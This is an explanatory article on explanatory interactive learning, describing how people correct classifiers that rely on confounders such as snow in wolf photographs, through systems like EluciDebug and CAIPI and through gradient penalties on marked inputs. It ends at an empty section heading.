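# Correcting machine-learning models through their explanations, from marked pixels to named concepts

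## What does it mean to correct a model through its explanation?

Explanatory interactive learning (XIL) trains a machine-learning model with help from a person who can correct the model's reasons as well as its answers. The model makes a prediction and displays an explanation of it. The person corrects the prediction, the explanation or both, and a training algorithm updates the model to match. Most XIL research concerns classifiers, programs that assign each input (such as a photograph, an email or a loan application) to one of a fixed set of categories. Developers usually train a classifier by collecting examples, labeling each with the right category, and running an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels. The algorithm checks only whether they match, so a model can reach the right labels for reasons its developers would reject.

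### Right answers, wrong reasons

The usual example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?*, in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built a bad classifier on purpose. They trained a simple classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose. It therefore labelled both huskies and wolves in snow as wolves, and was correct only about the wolves. The researchers then showed ten predictions, eight of them correct, to a small sample of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as a possible cue. After the same students saw which patches of each picture had determined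 the prediction, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

Snow in this example is a confounder, a feature that correlates with the right label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. (In causal inference, the word means a common cause of two things. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) favors reserving it for that meaning, but most of the XIL literature does not.) Confounders also occur in data where nobody planted them. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of held-out posts right. One of its cues was the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, nearly all of them labeled "Atheism". On web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy fell to 57.3%. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many such words by hand,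 did worse on the held-out posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would have meant picking the wrong one.

Models for detecting pneumonia have relied on metal tokens or chest tubes visible in X-rays from certain hospitals, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that combine text and images. Wu, Huang and Wu (2025), in *Beyond Spurious Signals*, report that large language models with image input also frequently rely on spurious correlations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that neither scaling nor naive fine-tuning easily resolves this problem.

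An algorithm can sometimes find and remove confounders by itself if it can assume something about them, for instance that they are easier to learn than the valid features. But the data alone do not determine which features are valid, because that depends on the task, which a person has to specify. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses the example of a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds appear over water more often, both in the world and in the photographs. The water is a confounder if the user wants to classify birds by their bodies, but it is the valid feature, and the body a distraction, if she wants to classify them by habitat.

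Labels are a poor way to correct a model's reasons. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* that a label can correct a model only when its answer is wrong. When the classifier calls a wolf in snow a wolf, the user can only agree, which adds another snowy wolf to the training data. More labels may not help either. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, used a set of five-by-five-pixel images that could be classified by either of two rules. One rule counts an image as positive if its four corners share a colour, and the other if the three middle pixels of the top row all differ in colour. Every image in the set satisfies both rules or neither, so even perfect labels for all of them would not show which rule the user had in mind.

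In the husky case, a photograph of a wolf on grass would distinguish a model that recognises wolves from one that recognises snow. Where such examples are easy to find, labels may be enough to correct the model, but the examples are often scarce or come too late.

### EluciDebug

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants her email program to file messages from her colleague Bob. Messages about hockey should go to the sports folder, messages about their joint project to the project folder, and the rest to a folder for Bob. If Alice moves one of Bob's hockey messages to the sports folder, the program cannot tell whether she moved it because of its topic or its sender. It could work this out from enough further messages, but the hockey season may be over by then. The remedy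 is to let Alice tell the program her reason. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) had already proposed a two-way exchange of explanations between user and program. EluciDebug, the 2015 prototype, was the first interactive system designed both to teach ordinary users how a classifier works and to let them explain corrections back to it.

EluciDebug looks like an email program. Underneath is a naive Bayes classifier, a model simple enough to show more or less whole. It scores each folder by multiplying the folder's share of all filed messages by a probability for every word in the new message, and the folder with the highest score wins. The probability of a word given a folder is

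Pr(word | folder) = (p + F) / (sum of p over all words + sum of F over all words)

where F is the number of times the word occurs in the messages already in that folder. The term p, usually 1, is there so that a word the folder has never contained does not get a probability of zero. It works like a number of imaginary extra occurrences, and EluciDebug hands it to the user. The screen shows a bar for each word and folder. Dragging the bar up raises p.

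Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which occur 40 times altogether in the hockey folder, and "stanley" accounts for four of the 40. The probability for "stanley" is (1 + 4) / (10 + 40), or 0.10. If the user drags the bar until p is 11, the probability becomes (11 + 4) / (20 + 40), or 0.25, and the word counts much more heavily toward hockey. The probabilities for the other nine words fall slightly because the denominator they share has grown. Users can also add words the classifier was ignoring and delete words it should not use.

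The researchers derived the design from a set of principles. Explanations should be sound (describe the model as it is) and complete (leave out nothing that matters) without overwhelming the reader. Users should be able to make corrections in the explanation itself and undo them. Above all, the system should always honour a correction and show its effect, however small. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study of learning thermostats in which people stopped giving feedback to a device that seemed to ignore it. Honouring feedback took some care even in so simple a model, because F grows as more messages arrive and the effect of a fixed p would fade. EluciDebug therefore rescales p to keep the user's adjustment in proportion. It marks the effects of a correction with green and red arrows beside every number that has changed and a grey background behind every message whose predicted folder has changed.

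These principles conflict. A complete account of a large neural network would overwhelm anyone, and the overview *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* finds no general method that satisfies them all. The principles were easier to satisfy in EluciDebug because its classifier started with only ten words, and increasing the number to 50 had not improved accuracy in preliminary tests.

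Seventy-seven people took part in the evaluation, none with more than introductory programming experience. They had 30 minutes to teach the program to separate hockey messages from baseball messages, starting from ten labelled examples and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty used the full system, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. The full system's users reached an average F1 score of 0.85 with an average of 47 labelled messages, while the other group reached 0.77 with 182. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds; 1 is perfect.)

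However, when the researchers retrained everyone's classifier afterwards on all the words in the labelled messages, the labellers came out ahead, with a score of 0.94 against 0.87 for the people who had corrected explanations. The labellers had provided almost four times as many labels, which outweighed the corrections once the model could use every word. Corrections still improved the classifier more per action, so the case for EluciDebug is strongest where labels are scarce, as they were for Alice. EluciDebug also left people better informed. On a test of how the classifier worked, users of the full system scored 15.8 out of 24 and the labellers 10.4, but most people in both groups failed every question about the role of folder size, even though the full system displayed it in a bar chart.

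### The loop and its three cases

Naive Bayes has a number for each word, which a user can change by dragging. A deep neural network may have millions of numbers, none of which stands for "snow". Teso and Kersting therefore do not have users edit these numbers directly. Their framework, which gave XIL its name, gets the explanation from a separate program and changes the model by retraining it.

1. **Choose an example.** The system picks an input from a pool of unlabelled ones, typically one on which the model is uncertain. This step comes from active learning, an older method in which a model asks a person for the labels likely to teach it most.
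2. **Predict.** The current model assigns a label.
3. **Explain.** An explainer works out which parts of the input drove the prediction. Teso and Kersting used LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues had introduced along with the husky. It removes parts of the input at random (words from a text, patches from a picture), records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The parts with the largest weights are the explanation.
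4. **Receive a correction.** The user sees the input, the prediction and the explanation, and supplies a label and, if needed, a correction to the explanation.
5. **Retrain.** The system adds the feedback to the training data and fits the model again. Teso and Kersting's own implementation, CAIPI, does this by turning the correction into extra training examples.

The rounds continue until the model is good enough or the budget runs out. The user's task in step 4 depends on which of three cases she meets. If the prediction and the explanation are both correct, the model is right for the right reasons and she does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the model is wrong for the wrong reasons and she supplies the correct label, as in active learning. If the prediction is correct but the explanation is not, as with the wolf in snow, the model is right for the wrong reasons and she gives an explanation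 correction, a statement that a given reason is wrong. Other XIL methods also accept statements that a reason is right or missing.

The scheme has no case for a wrong prediction with a reasonable explanation, because Teso and Kersting hold that the explanation of a wrong prediction is necessarily wrong too. That seems too strong. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a neural network that mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one because of the fretboard, and they take the explanation as a sign that the network was not behaving unreasonably. A user who sees the wrong label but the right part of the picture highlighted cannot report this using the scheme's three cases.

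Explanations change what people believe about a model. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three training sessions with identical images, predictions and labels. The share who thought the system had learned the correct rule was 35% without explanations, 65% with explanations that settled on the correct rule, and 12% with explanations that never did. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), a longer first version of the work, they warn that a barely trained model's explanations can be arbitrarily bad and draw the user's attention to the wrong things. They suggest holding explanations back for the first few rounds.

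However, the students only watched. The experiments that tested whether corrections improve a model used a simulated user, a program that supplies corrections from known ground truth. Simulated users remain common. For example, *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) used ready-made outlines of the people in 1,830 photographs in place of a user's marks.

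### What a correction can refer to

Highlighted words and patches are only one kind of explanation. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* distinguishes four kinds and illustrates each with a bank's loan decision. The corrections in the last column are examples of how a loan officer might respond.

| Explanation | What the loan officer sees | What she might correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
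| Saliency map: a score for each part of the input | How much Job, Salary and Age each counted | Age should not count |
| Training examples: past cases that most influenced the decision | A similar application that the bank approved | That approval was a mistake |
| Rule: a condition that summarises the model's behaviour | "Approve if Salary > 50k and Age > 24" | Add "Employed = true" |
| Concepts: properties or categories that a person can name or recognise | The applicant is a "professional" | This applicant is not one |

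A saliency map concerns a single applicant, while a rule covers many, so one edit to a rule can change many decisions. The more important difference, shown in the last column, is each explanation's vocabulary, the set of things that a correction to the model can refer to. Vocabularies vary in granularity, which is how fine or coarse their units are, from a single pixel, about as fine as a unit gets, to a coarse category such as "professional".

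CAIPI defines a correction as the set of components that the explanation marked as relevant and that the user considers irrelevant. A user can therefore remove the snow, but cannot add the wolf's muzzle if the explanation left it out. EluciDebug let users add any words they liked, and they added 34.5 on average, but they could add only words. Someone whose reason is "this is about ice hockey" has to express it through words such as "puck", "goalie" and "rink", which probably accounts for some of the additions.

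The user then has to translate her reason into the model's units, and Friedrich and colleagues note that the software may need to convert her feedback again into a form the model can process. Meaning can get lost in these translations. Suppose a saliency map highlights a red sports car. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* asks whether the prediction depended on the presence of a car, the type of car or its colour. A user who marks the region as irrelevant rejects all three, even if she objects only to the colour. Satriani and colleagues complain more generally that current explanation methods give users very limited ways to send higher-level information back to a model.

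An explanation cannot always express a model's reasons in the terms it uses. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME explains a picture by the presence or absence of patches, but the sepia tone is not confined to any one patch, so a user who spots the problem has nothing to mark.

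## In what terms do people correct a model when they are free to choose?

EluciDebug limited people to corrections in words, and CAIPI limited them to marks on the parts of an explanation. In 2007, eight years before EluciDebug, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues studied how people would express their objections without such limits. Their study, *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, used paper and pens instead of an interface.

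### Thirteen people and a pile of printed email

The participants were 13 students with no background in computer science. They sat at a table with printed emails and talked aloud while a camera recorded them. The 122 messages came from the archive of one employee of the energy company Enron, who had filed them in four folders: Personal, Resume, Bankrupt and Enron News. A classifier had predicted a folder for each message, and the printout explained the prediction in one of three forms. A rule-based explanation might state that every message from a certain address goes in Resume. A keyword explanation listed up to five words that counted most for the folder and up to five that counted most against it. A similarity explanation showed the earlier message that had contributed most to the prediction. Participants could write, cross out or say whatever they thought would improve the predictions.

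In 45 minutes each, the participants made a total of 331 suggestions and complaints, about 25 per person. The researchers sorted these by the change each would require.

| Change | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use different words | 53% | "Changes" and "policy" should point to Enron News |
| Change how much a word counts | 12% | "Payroll" should rank above "year" |
| Read the text differently | 10% | Recognise a web address as such |
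| Combine features | 5% | Take a first and last name together |
| Use relations | 4% | File a reply with the message it answers |
| Other, mostly changes to the algorithm | 16% | Allow "not" in rules |

Participants could give any feedback they wanted, and more than half of it concerned which words the classifier should use. However, they had just read explanations made of words, and the form of an explanation influenced the form of the feedback. Keyword explanations, which rank words, prompted 69% of the requests to change a word's weight. Similarity explanations, which outline the words that two messages share, prompted 63% of the suggestions to combine features.

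The participants were also sorting somebody else's mail. Of their suggestions, 30% relied on knowledge of English, 36% on common sense and only 15% on knowledge of Enron, such as who its chief executive was; the rest were mostly too vague to classify. People correcting a program that sorts their own mail would probably draw more on private knowledge. On 22% of the messages, the participants and the classifier both disagreed with how the owner had filed them, and Stumpf and colleagues suspect that the owner sometimes knew something nobody else did.

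The researchers thought that two common learning algorithms, naive Bayes and Ripper (which learns a list of if-then rules), could use 27% of the feedback with little alteration. This feedback asked for changes to words, weights and combinations, and relied only on knowledge of English. Another 24% asked for the same kinds of change but relied on common sense, for instance that "qualifications" is a word to expect in job applications. That kind of knowledge was much harder to supply to a program in 2007 than it is now. The remaining half called for new research. Some complaints were about the explanation rather than the classifier. One participant objected that "points" was the only keyword in a similarity explanation, but the classifier had used every word in the message and the explanation had omitted most of them.

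Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) reported the paper study again in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* and added two experiments that used its feedback. After the sessions, they fed the participants' suggestions about words and weights to a naive Bayes classifier. For comparison, they trained another naive Bayes classifier on the participants' corrected folders alone. The test set was 371 new messages from two of the folders, Personal and Enron News.

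The first of these experiments turned participants' suggestions into constraints on the model. If a participant had rejected a word, the program deleted it from the model. If she had promoted a word, the program required it to count in favour of her folder and to predict that folder better than the ten strongest words she had not chosen. The researchers varied how strictly the program enforced these requirements, with little effect. Compared with using corrected folders alone, accuracy was on average five percentage points lower with feedback from keyword explanations and about three points lower with feedback from similarity explanations. Participants had often proposed obvious words, such as "enron" for Enron News, which naive Bayes had already learned to use. Other constraints pushed the model's parameters to worse values than it would have found without them.

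In the other experiment, the program treated each participant as a second, crude classifier. It collected the words the participant considered important for each folder, counted how many of them occurred in each unsorted message, and weighted the count by naive Bayes's own confidence in that folder. It then took the ten messages for which one folder most clearly outscored the others and added them to the training data under that folder's label. The researchers call this user co-training. With feedback from keyword explanations, it did better than corrected folders alone for 11 of the 13 participants, and average accuracy rose from 64% to 77%. With feedback from similarity explanations, it did better for seven of 12, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants had understood the similarity explanations poorly (only four of the 13 could predict where the classifier would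 put a new message), which may be why this feedback helped less.

Even 77% is barely better than the 76% a program would have scored by filing every message in Personal, where 283 of the 371 test messages belonged. The comparison between the two methods is more informative than either score. The same people's suggestions lowered accuracy when the algorithm applied them strictly and raised it when the algorithm used them as hints about unsorted mail.

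### Choosing concepts from a list

Unlike an email, a photograph isn't already divided into units, such as words, that both a person and a classifier can use, so it is less obvious what people would refer to. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, cite two relevant studies. In one, the concepts that people identified in images varied widely and were less useful to a model than the concepts it selected itself. In the other, people preferred to see 32 concepts or fewer. However, both studies gave people a list of concepts instead of letting them name concepts in their own words.

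In *Selective Concept Models* (2023), Barker, Collins and colleagues showed 30 people in the United States photographs of birds and a list of 28 concepts, such as size, bill shape and nape colour. Participants ticked whichever concepts they thought relevant for predicting the species. Each judged 30 photographs, making 900 selections in all. For one bird, a participant ticked size, shape, head pattern, wing colour and eye colour. Another ticked nine concepts, including the colours of the breast, belly, forehead and bill. A third ticked six, mostly to do with the bill and wings. Size was the only concept all three chose. When several people judged the same photograph, their selections differed by 9.6 concepts on average.

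Barker and colleagues then gave the selections to a classifier that could predict a species from any subset of the 28 concepts. During training, they had switched off random subsets and told the network which concepts were off. With six concepts chosen by people, the classifier got 42.7% of species right, which was worse than the 55.5% it got with six chosen at random. With six chosen by a selection algorithm, it got 75.5%, about the same as the 75.3% it got with all 28.

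This comparison favours the algorithm, which picks the concepts that leave the classifier least uncertain about the photograph. The score also measures how useful a concept is to this classifier, and a person identifying birds might do better with different ones. But random selection has no such advantage, and it still beat the participants. They tended to pick general features, such as shape and bill length, and rarely picked nape colour or under-tail colour, which some of them said they had trouble understanding. A user who corrects such a model in the terms she finds natural may therefore be adjusting the concepts that matter least to its answer.

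The figure of 32 comes from Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first part of the study, most participants looked at photographs of scenes, each with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and ticked the concepts they could see. With 8 concepts listed, they found 71.7% of the concepts present and took a median of 17.4 seconds per photograph. With 32, they found 56.8% and took 46.2 seconds.

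In the second part, participants chose their preferred explanation from versions with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts. Bar charts showed how many of the model's predictions each version explained correctly, so that participants could weigh simplicity against correctness. Of the participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. So 32 is closer to the most that people would accept than to the number they liked best, though the exact limit depends partly on the options, which included nothing between 32 and 64. The participants also knew little about machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues think that developers looking for a fault might accept longer lists.

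The methods they examined drew on between 112 and 1,197 concepts. In a vocabulary for corrections, a longer list is more likely to include the user's reason but makes that reason harder to find.

### The middle level of description

Psychologists have long studied how people choose among the names that fit a thing. A husky is an animal, a dog and a husky, and most people who see one will say "dog". Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) called categories at this middle level "basic" in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, and argued that they carry the most information and are the most distinct from one another.

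Animals in general have little in common, so a listener learns little from hearing that something is an animal. Dogs resemble each other in many ways and differ plainly from cats and horses, so a listener learns much more from the word "dog". Huskies also have a great deal in common, but they share most of it with other dogs, so the word "husky" adds only a little and choosing it requires a closer look. Rosch and colleagues express part of this through cue validity, which is how reliably a feature indicates a category. Barking is good evidence that something is a dog but poor evidence that it is a husky, since other dogs bark too.

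The level at which people naturally categorise things depends on what they know. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) compared how people categorise things inside and outside their field of expertise. In their own field, experts used narrower names as often as basic ones, categorised things at the narrower level just as fast, and found the narrower categories just as distinct. For example, a birdwatcher sees a chipping sparrow where a novice sees only a bird, because she knows which features separate it from other sparrows.

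These experiments studied how people identify objects, so applying them to how people correct classifiers is an extrapolation, though it seems a reasonable one. Someone who spots the fault in the husky classifier will say that it is looking at the snow. She is unlikely to list the pixels, and "the background" would be vaguer than what she means. The findings also fit the bird study, in which people without special training preferred shape and bill length to nape colour. Barker and colleagues recruited no experts and note that experts might have chosen differently. If experts do choose differently, no single level of detail will suit everyone who has to correct a model, and a list that a dermatologist finds too crude could be unusable for her patient.

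### How users' terms differ from a model's

A user's terms can be finer than the model's, coarser, relational or dependent on context. The email study contains an example of each.

One participant thought that a message belonged in Resume because it had "job" in the subject line. The classifier could not make this distinction because its only feature for "job" recorded whether the word occurred anywhere in the subject or body. A developer can fix this by splitting the feature in two, if she knows in advance which distinctions users will want. A user correcting a saliency map has the same problem if she objects to the colour of a highlighted sports car but not to the car itself.

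Another participant said that last names would be better indicators. This term is coarser than the classifier's features, which included each name in the training messages but not last names as a group. A user can approximate a coarse term by listing its members, as EluciDebug's users could do for hockey, but the list will miss every name that has not yet appeared.

Coarse terms can also have unclear boundaries. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students judged in two separate sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. On borderline cases such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often with their own earlier answers. A user who tells a model to ignore the furniture in a room has therefore not made clear whether it should ignore the bookends, and might give different answers if asked at different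 times.

Relational terms are harder to accommodate. One participant wanted a message filed in Enron News because it came from the company's chairman. The classifier had a feature for each sender, so it could have learned to treat this man's address as a sign of company news. But "chairman" describes his relation to Enron, so the participant's rule would also apply to his successor. The classifier also considers one message at a time, so no choice of words or weights can express the suggestion to file a reply with the message it answers. Stumpf and colleagues regarded a learning system that users could easily extend with new relations as an open research problem.

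The last difference is that people's corrections can depend on context. One participant asked whether the computer knew the difference between "resumé" and "resume", since people also use the second word when they are not talking about jobs. Many writers omit the accent, so "resume" should count toward the Resume folder in "I attach my resume" but not in "talks will resume on Monday". Naive Bayes gives a word the same weight in every message, and the user can only raise or lower that weight. She can't specify when the word should count. Raising the weight puts messages about resuming talks in the Resume folder, while lowering it leaves out job applications.

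## How does marking pixels or words change a model?

Marking individual examples avoids the problem of "resume", at least in principle, because the user can mark the word as irrelevant in the message about talks and leave it unmarked in the job application. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, chose marks of this kind because many features matter only in particular examples. The marks then change the model through retraining. CAIPI adds altered examples to the training data, whereas Ross and colleagues add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises.

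### Copies with the marked part changed

When a user marks part of an example as irrelevant, CAIPI makes a few copies of the example, changes the marked part in each and keeps everything else, including the label. It then adds the copies to the training data and retrains the model. For example, if the user marks the snow behind a wolf, CAIPI adds pictures of the same wolf against other backgrounds, still labelled "wolf", so snow becomes a less reliable cue.

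Teso and Kersting list three ways to change the marked part. The program can fill it with random values, switch it to some alternative value, or replace it with the same part from another example of the same class. The third option would not help with the husky classifier, because every other wolf also stands in snow. The procedure as they define it also changes only one marked part in each new copy of an example, so if the snow covers ten patches, nine of them remain in every copy. In their experiment with photographs of clothing, however, they randomised the whole confounder at once. The method's great advantage is that it works with any model and any kind of saliency map, because it changes only the training data.

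Teso and Kersting use a linear classifier to explain why this works. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts from the sign of the total. Suppose there are two features. "Muzzle" is 1 for a wolf's muzzle and −1 for a husky's, and "background" is 1 for snow and −1 for grass. The training data are a wolf in snow, (1, 1), and a husky on grass, (−1, −1). A support vector machine (SVM) finds the smallest weights that give every wolf a score of at least 1 and every husky a score of at most −1. Here both weights are 0.5, so half of the wolf's score comes from the snow.

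The user now marks the snow, and CAIPI adds a copy of the wolf, placed on grass, (1, −1). With the old weights the copy scores 0, which is too low. The smallest weights that satisfy all three examples are 1 for the muzzle and 0 for the background. The wolf and its copy then both lie on the margin, the line where the score is exactly 1. Since they differ only in their background, they can have the same score only if the background weight is 0, so the weight vector is at right angles to the background axis. With real data the copies only push the weights in this direction, because copies beyond the margin have no influence on an SVM.

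Whether corrections are enough to change a model depends on the model. Teso and Kersting used the five-by-five colour images in which the corner rule and the top-row rule always agree. Each feature recorded whether a pair of pixels had the same colour, with one feature for each of the 300 possible pairs. A simulated user followed one of the rules and marked any highlighted pixel that the rule did not need. These corrections hardly affected a standard (L2) SVM, which keeps the sum of the squared weights small, but clearly affected an L1 SVM, which keeps the sum of the absolute values of the weights small. Without corrections, the L1 SVM leaned toward the top-row rule. Corrections turned it toward the corner rule if the user followed that rule, and otherwise made it learn the top-row rule faster.

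This happens because the two SVMs treat redundant features differently. An L2 SVM penalizes the sum of squared weights, which falls from 1 to 0.5 when a weight of 1 is split into two halves. It therefore tends to spread its weight over all the useful features, and it could fit the corrected examples while still using both rules. An L1 SVM penalizes the sum of absolute values, which stays at 1 after the split. It sets most weights to zero, so it is more likely to drop a rule that the copies have made less useful. A user who marks the right pixels can still fail to correct the model because a developer chose the wrong kind of classifier, and the saliency map would not reveal the cause.

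The best-known result for CAIPI comes from Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten categories. Teso and Kersting added a confounder to each picture, a grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square indicated the category in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network trained without corrections got 48.2% of the test pictures right. Adding one altered copy of every training picture raised this to 82.1%, three copies to 85.1% and five to 85.8%. The shade still indicates the category in half of the training data with one copy per picture, and in a sixth of it with five. A program supplied a perfect mark for every training picture at the start, so the experiment involved no person and no loop of predictions and corrections.

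They also tried CAIPI on the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. A feature-selection algorithm picked about a fifth of the words as relevant, and a simulated user marked any other word that appeared in an explanation. The explanations matched the list of relevant words more closely with these corrections than without them. So a text classifier can learn from marked words, though a person's list of relevant words may differ from the algorithm's.

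### A penalty on the gradient

The gradient at a pixel is how fast a neural network's output would change if that pixel changed slightly. The gradients at all the pixels form a saliency map. In Ross and colleagues' tests on small images of digits, computing such a map took about 0.00005 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for LIME, so it is practical to compute one for every picture at every step of training.

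The loss, the quantity that training minimises, has three terms in Ross and colleagues' version:

L = −Σ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σ (Aₙᵢ × ∂(Σₖ log pₙₖ)/∂xₙᵢ)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first and last terms are standard. The first is large when the network gives a low probability p to the correct category k of example n (y is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others). The last keeps the network's internal numbers, its weights θ, small. The middle term contains the user's marks. A is 1 if she has marked input i of example n as irrelevant and 0 if she has not. For each marked input, the term takes the gradient of the log-probabilities, summed over the categories, and squares it. Unmarked inputs add nothing, and the constant λ₁ sets how much the marks count.

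In the wolf-in-snow example, both features equal 1, and the classifier converts its score into a probability using the logistic function. Weights of 1 for the muzzle and 3 for the background give a score of 4 and a probability of 0.982 for "wolf". Weights of 4 and 0 give the same score and probability. The first term of the loss is 0.018 in both cases, so training on the label alone would not favour either classifier. Once the user marks the background, the penalty depends on the gradient for that feature, which is the background weight times (1 − 2 × 0.982). The gradient is −2.89 for the classifier that uses snow and 0 for the one that does not, and the squares are 8.36 and 0. If λ₁ is 0.01, the losses (without the last term) are 0.102 and 0.018, so training will favour the classifier that ignores the snow.

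Developers usually tune a constant like λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out data. This fails if the held-out data contain the same confounder. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal in size, and report that a tenfold error makes little difference. If λ₁ is far too large, the labels stop affecting training and the network's predictions become random. Their method penalises gradients on irrelevant inputs instead of requiring large ones on relevant inputs because nobody knows how large those should be. When a network gives one answer a probability close to 1, a small change to even the most relevant pixel may have almost no effect.

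They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with grey squares, the dataset on which Teso and Kersting based their clothing data. An uncorrected network got 55% of the test digits right. With every square marked, a network trained with the penalty got 96% right, the same as a network trained on digits without squares. On the clothing pictures, Teso and Kersting found that training with the penalty gave 85.3% accuracy, about the same as training with three to five altered copies.

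On the colour images, a neural network consistently learned the corner rule, whereas the L1 SVM had tended to use the top-row rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant made the network switch to the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data, but only 50 if every training batch included some marked images.

Ross and colleagues also propose a procedure for users who do not know what to mark. A program trains a network, marks the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trains another network with those marks, and repeats. An expert then chooses among networks that are accurate for different reasons. On the digits, one repetition restored normal accuracy, but by the last repetition the networks had begun to use some of the squares again.

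### Variants, and marks for what is relevant

Several later methods keep the added penalty but apply it to a different saliency map. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) uses Grad-CAM, a coarser map computed near the end of an image network, where features correspond to visual patterns larger than single pixels. Right for the Better Reasons (RBR) uses influence functions, which estimate how changing a training example would alter the model. Contextual Decomposition Explanation Penalization (CDEP) splits the network's output into the part due to the marked region and the part due to everything else, and penalises the first part.

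*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced HINT, in which the user marks what is relevant rather than what is irrelevant. Training then rewards the network for relying on what is marked. This is closer to how people normally give reasons, but it does not rule out relying on anything else. A network rewarded for using the wolf's muzzle can still use the snow.

CAIPI has no direct way to add a feature that the explanation missed, but a user can get much the same effect by marking what matters and having the program treat the rest of the picture as irrelevant. Satriani and colleagues did this with photographs of people, leaving the person unchanged and distorting everything outside the outline, for instance by inverting or shifting the colours. The gradient penalty can be used in the same way. When Ross and colleagues penalised every pixel except the four corners, their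 network reached 95% accuracy on the colour images with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without any marks. Marking the relevant area can therefore greatly reduce the number of labelled examples needed, but the user has to know where that area is.

### Diseased leaves and photographs of people

Schramowski and colleagues found a confounder that was already in their data, so they did not have to plant one. To detect a fungal leaf disease in sugar beet, they took images of healthy and infected leaf discs lying on agar, a nutrient jelly. Some were ordinary colour images, and others were hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths, including some outside the visible range. Neural networks separated healthy from infected samples with an accuracy of 89% on the colour images and 99% on the hyperspectral ones. This was suspiciously high, since only about half of the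 infected samples had visible spots. Grad-CAM maps showed that, even when spots were visible, the hyperspectral network was recognising infected samples by the agar, which reflected light differently around infected leaves.

A plant physiologist examined the maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The researchers simulated the rest of the interaction, using outlines of the leaf tissue as her marks, and retrained the networks with the penalty. The hyperspectral network's accuracy fell to 95%, but the test images had the same agar that gives away the class. The researchers therefore replaced the background of the test images. With the average background of the training images, the original network got 81% right and the corrected one 87%. With the average of the full images, the original network fell to 50%, no better than guessing, while the corrected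 one got 82%. This is stronger evidence than any saliency map, because the researchers changed the confounder itself and measured the effect on the predictions.

The same correction did not work on the colour images. None of the settings the researchers tried made that network ignore the background completely. The hyperspectral network had other evidence to use, since diseased tissue differs from healthy tissue mainly at wavelengths that a colour image leaves out. A penalty can discourage a network from relying on the background, but it cannot supply evidence that the images lack. The physiologist could not always have marked the right evidence either, because when an infection is too recent to have caused visible spots, even an expert cannot be sure which part of the leaf should count.

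The results for photographs of people are weaker. Satriani and colleagues corrected a network that classified people as male or female with an initial accuracy of 74.6%. They tried CAIPI, the gradient penalty and a combination of the two in 22 configurations. The saliency maps usually improved. In one combined run, the share of saliency on the background fell from 74% to 51%. But only two of the 22 runs improved accuracy, and the better one reached 75.4%, or about two more correct photographs in a test set of 257. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones, so some of the lost accuracy may come from relying less on background cues that still worked there.

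The researchers also report that errors became more evenly balanced between the sexes. In the run they cite, women's share of the errors fell from 53.8% to 52.0%. But accuracy in that run also dropped to 66.1%, so the network misclassified over a quarter more women than before, which is hard to call fairer. The marks were also too coarse for the problem because the outlines included people's clothes. A network that relied on stereotypes about clothing would have satisfied the marks perfectly.

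In their experiments, corrections mostly worked better on photographs that the network had classified correctly and confidently than on ones it was unsure about. This finding may be useful elsewhere, though it is the opposite of the usual advice in active learning. It makes sense if the purpose is to find models that are right for the wrong reasons, because a model relying on a confounder that predicts the label well will give confident, correct answers.

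### Six methods on the same data

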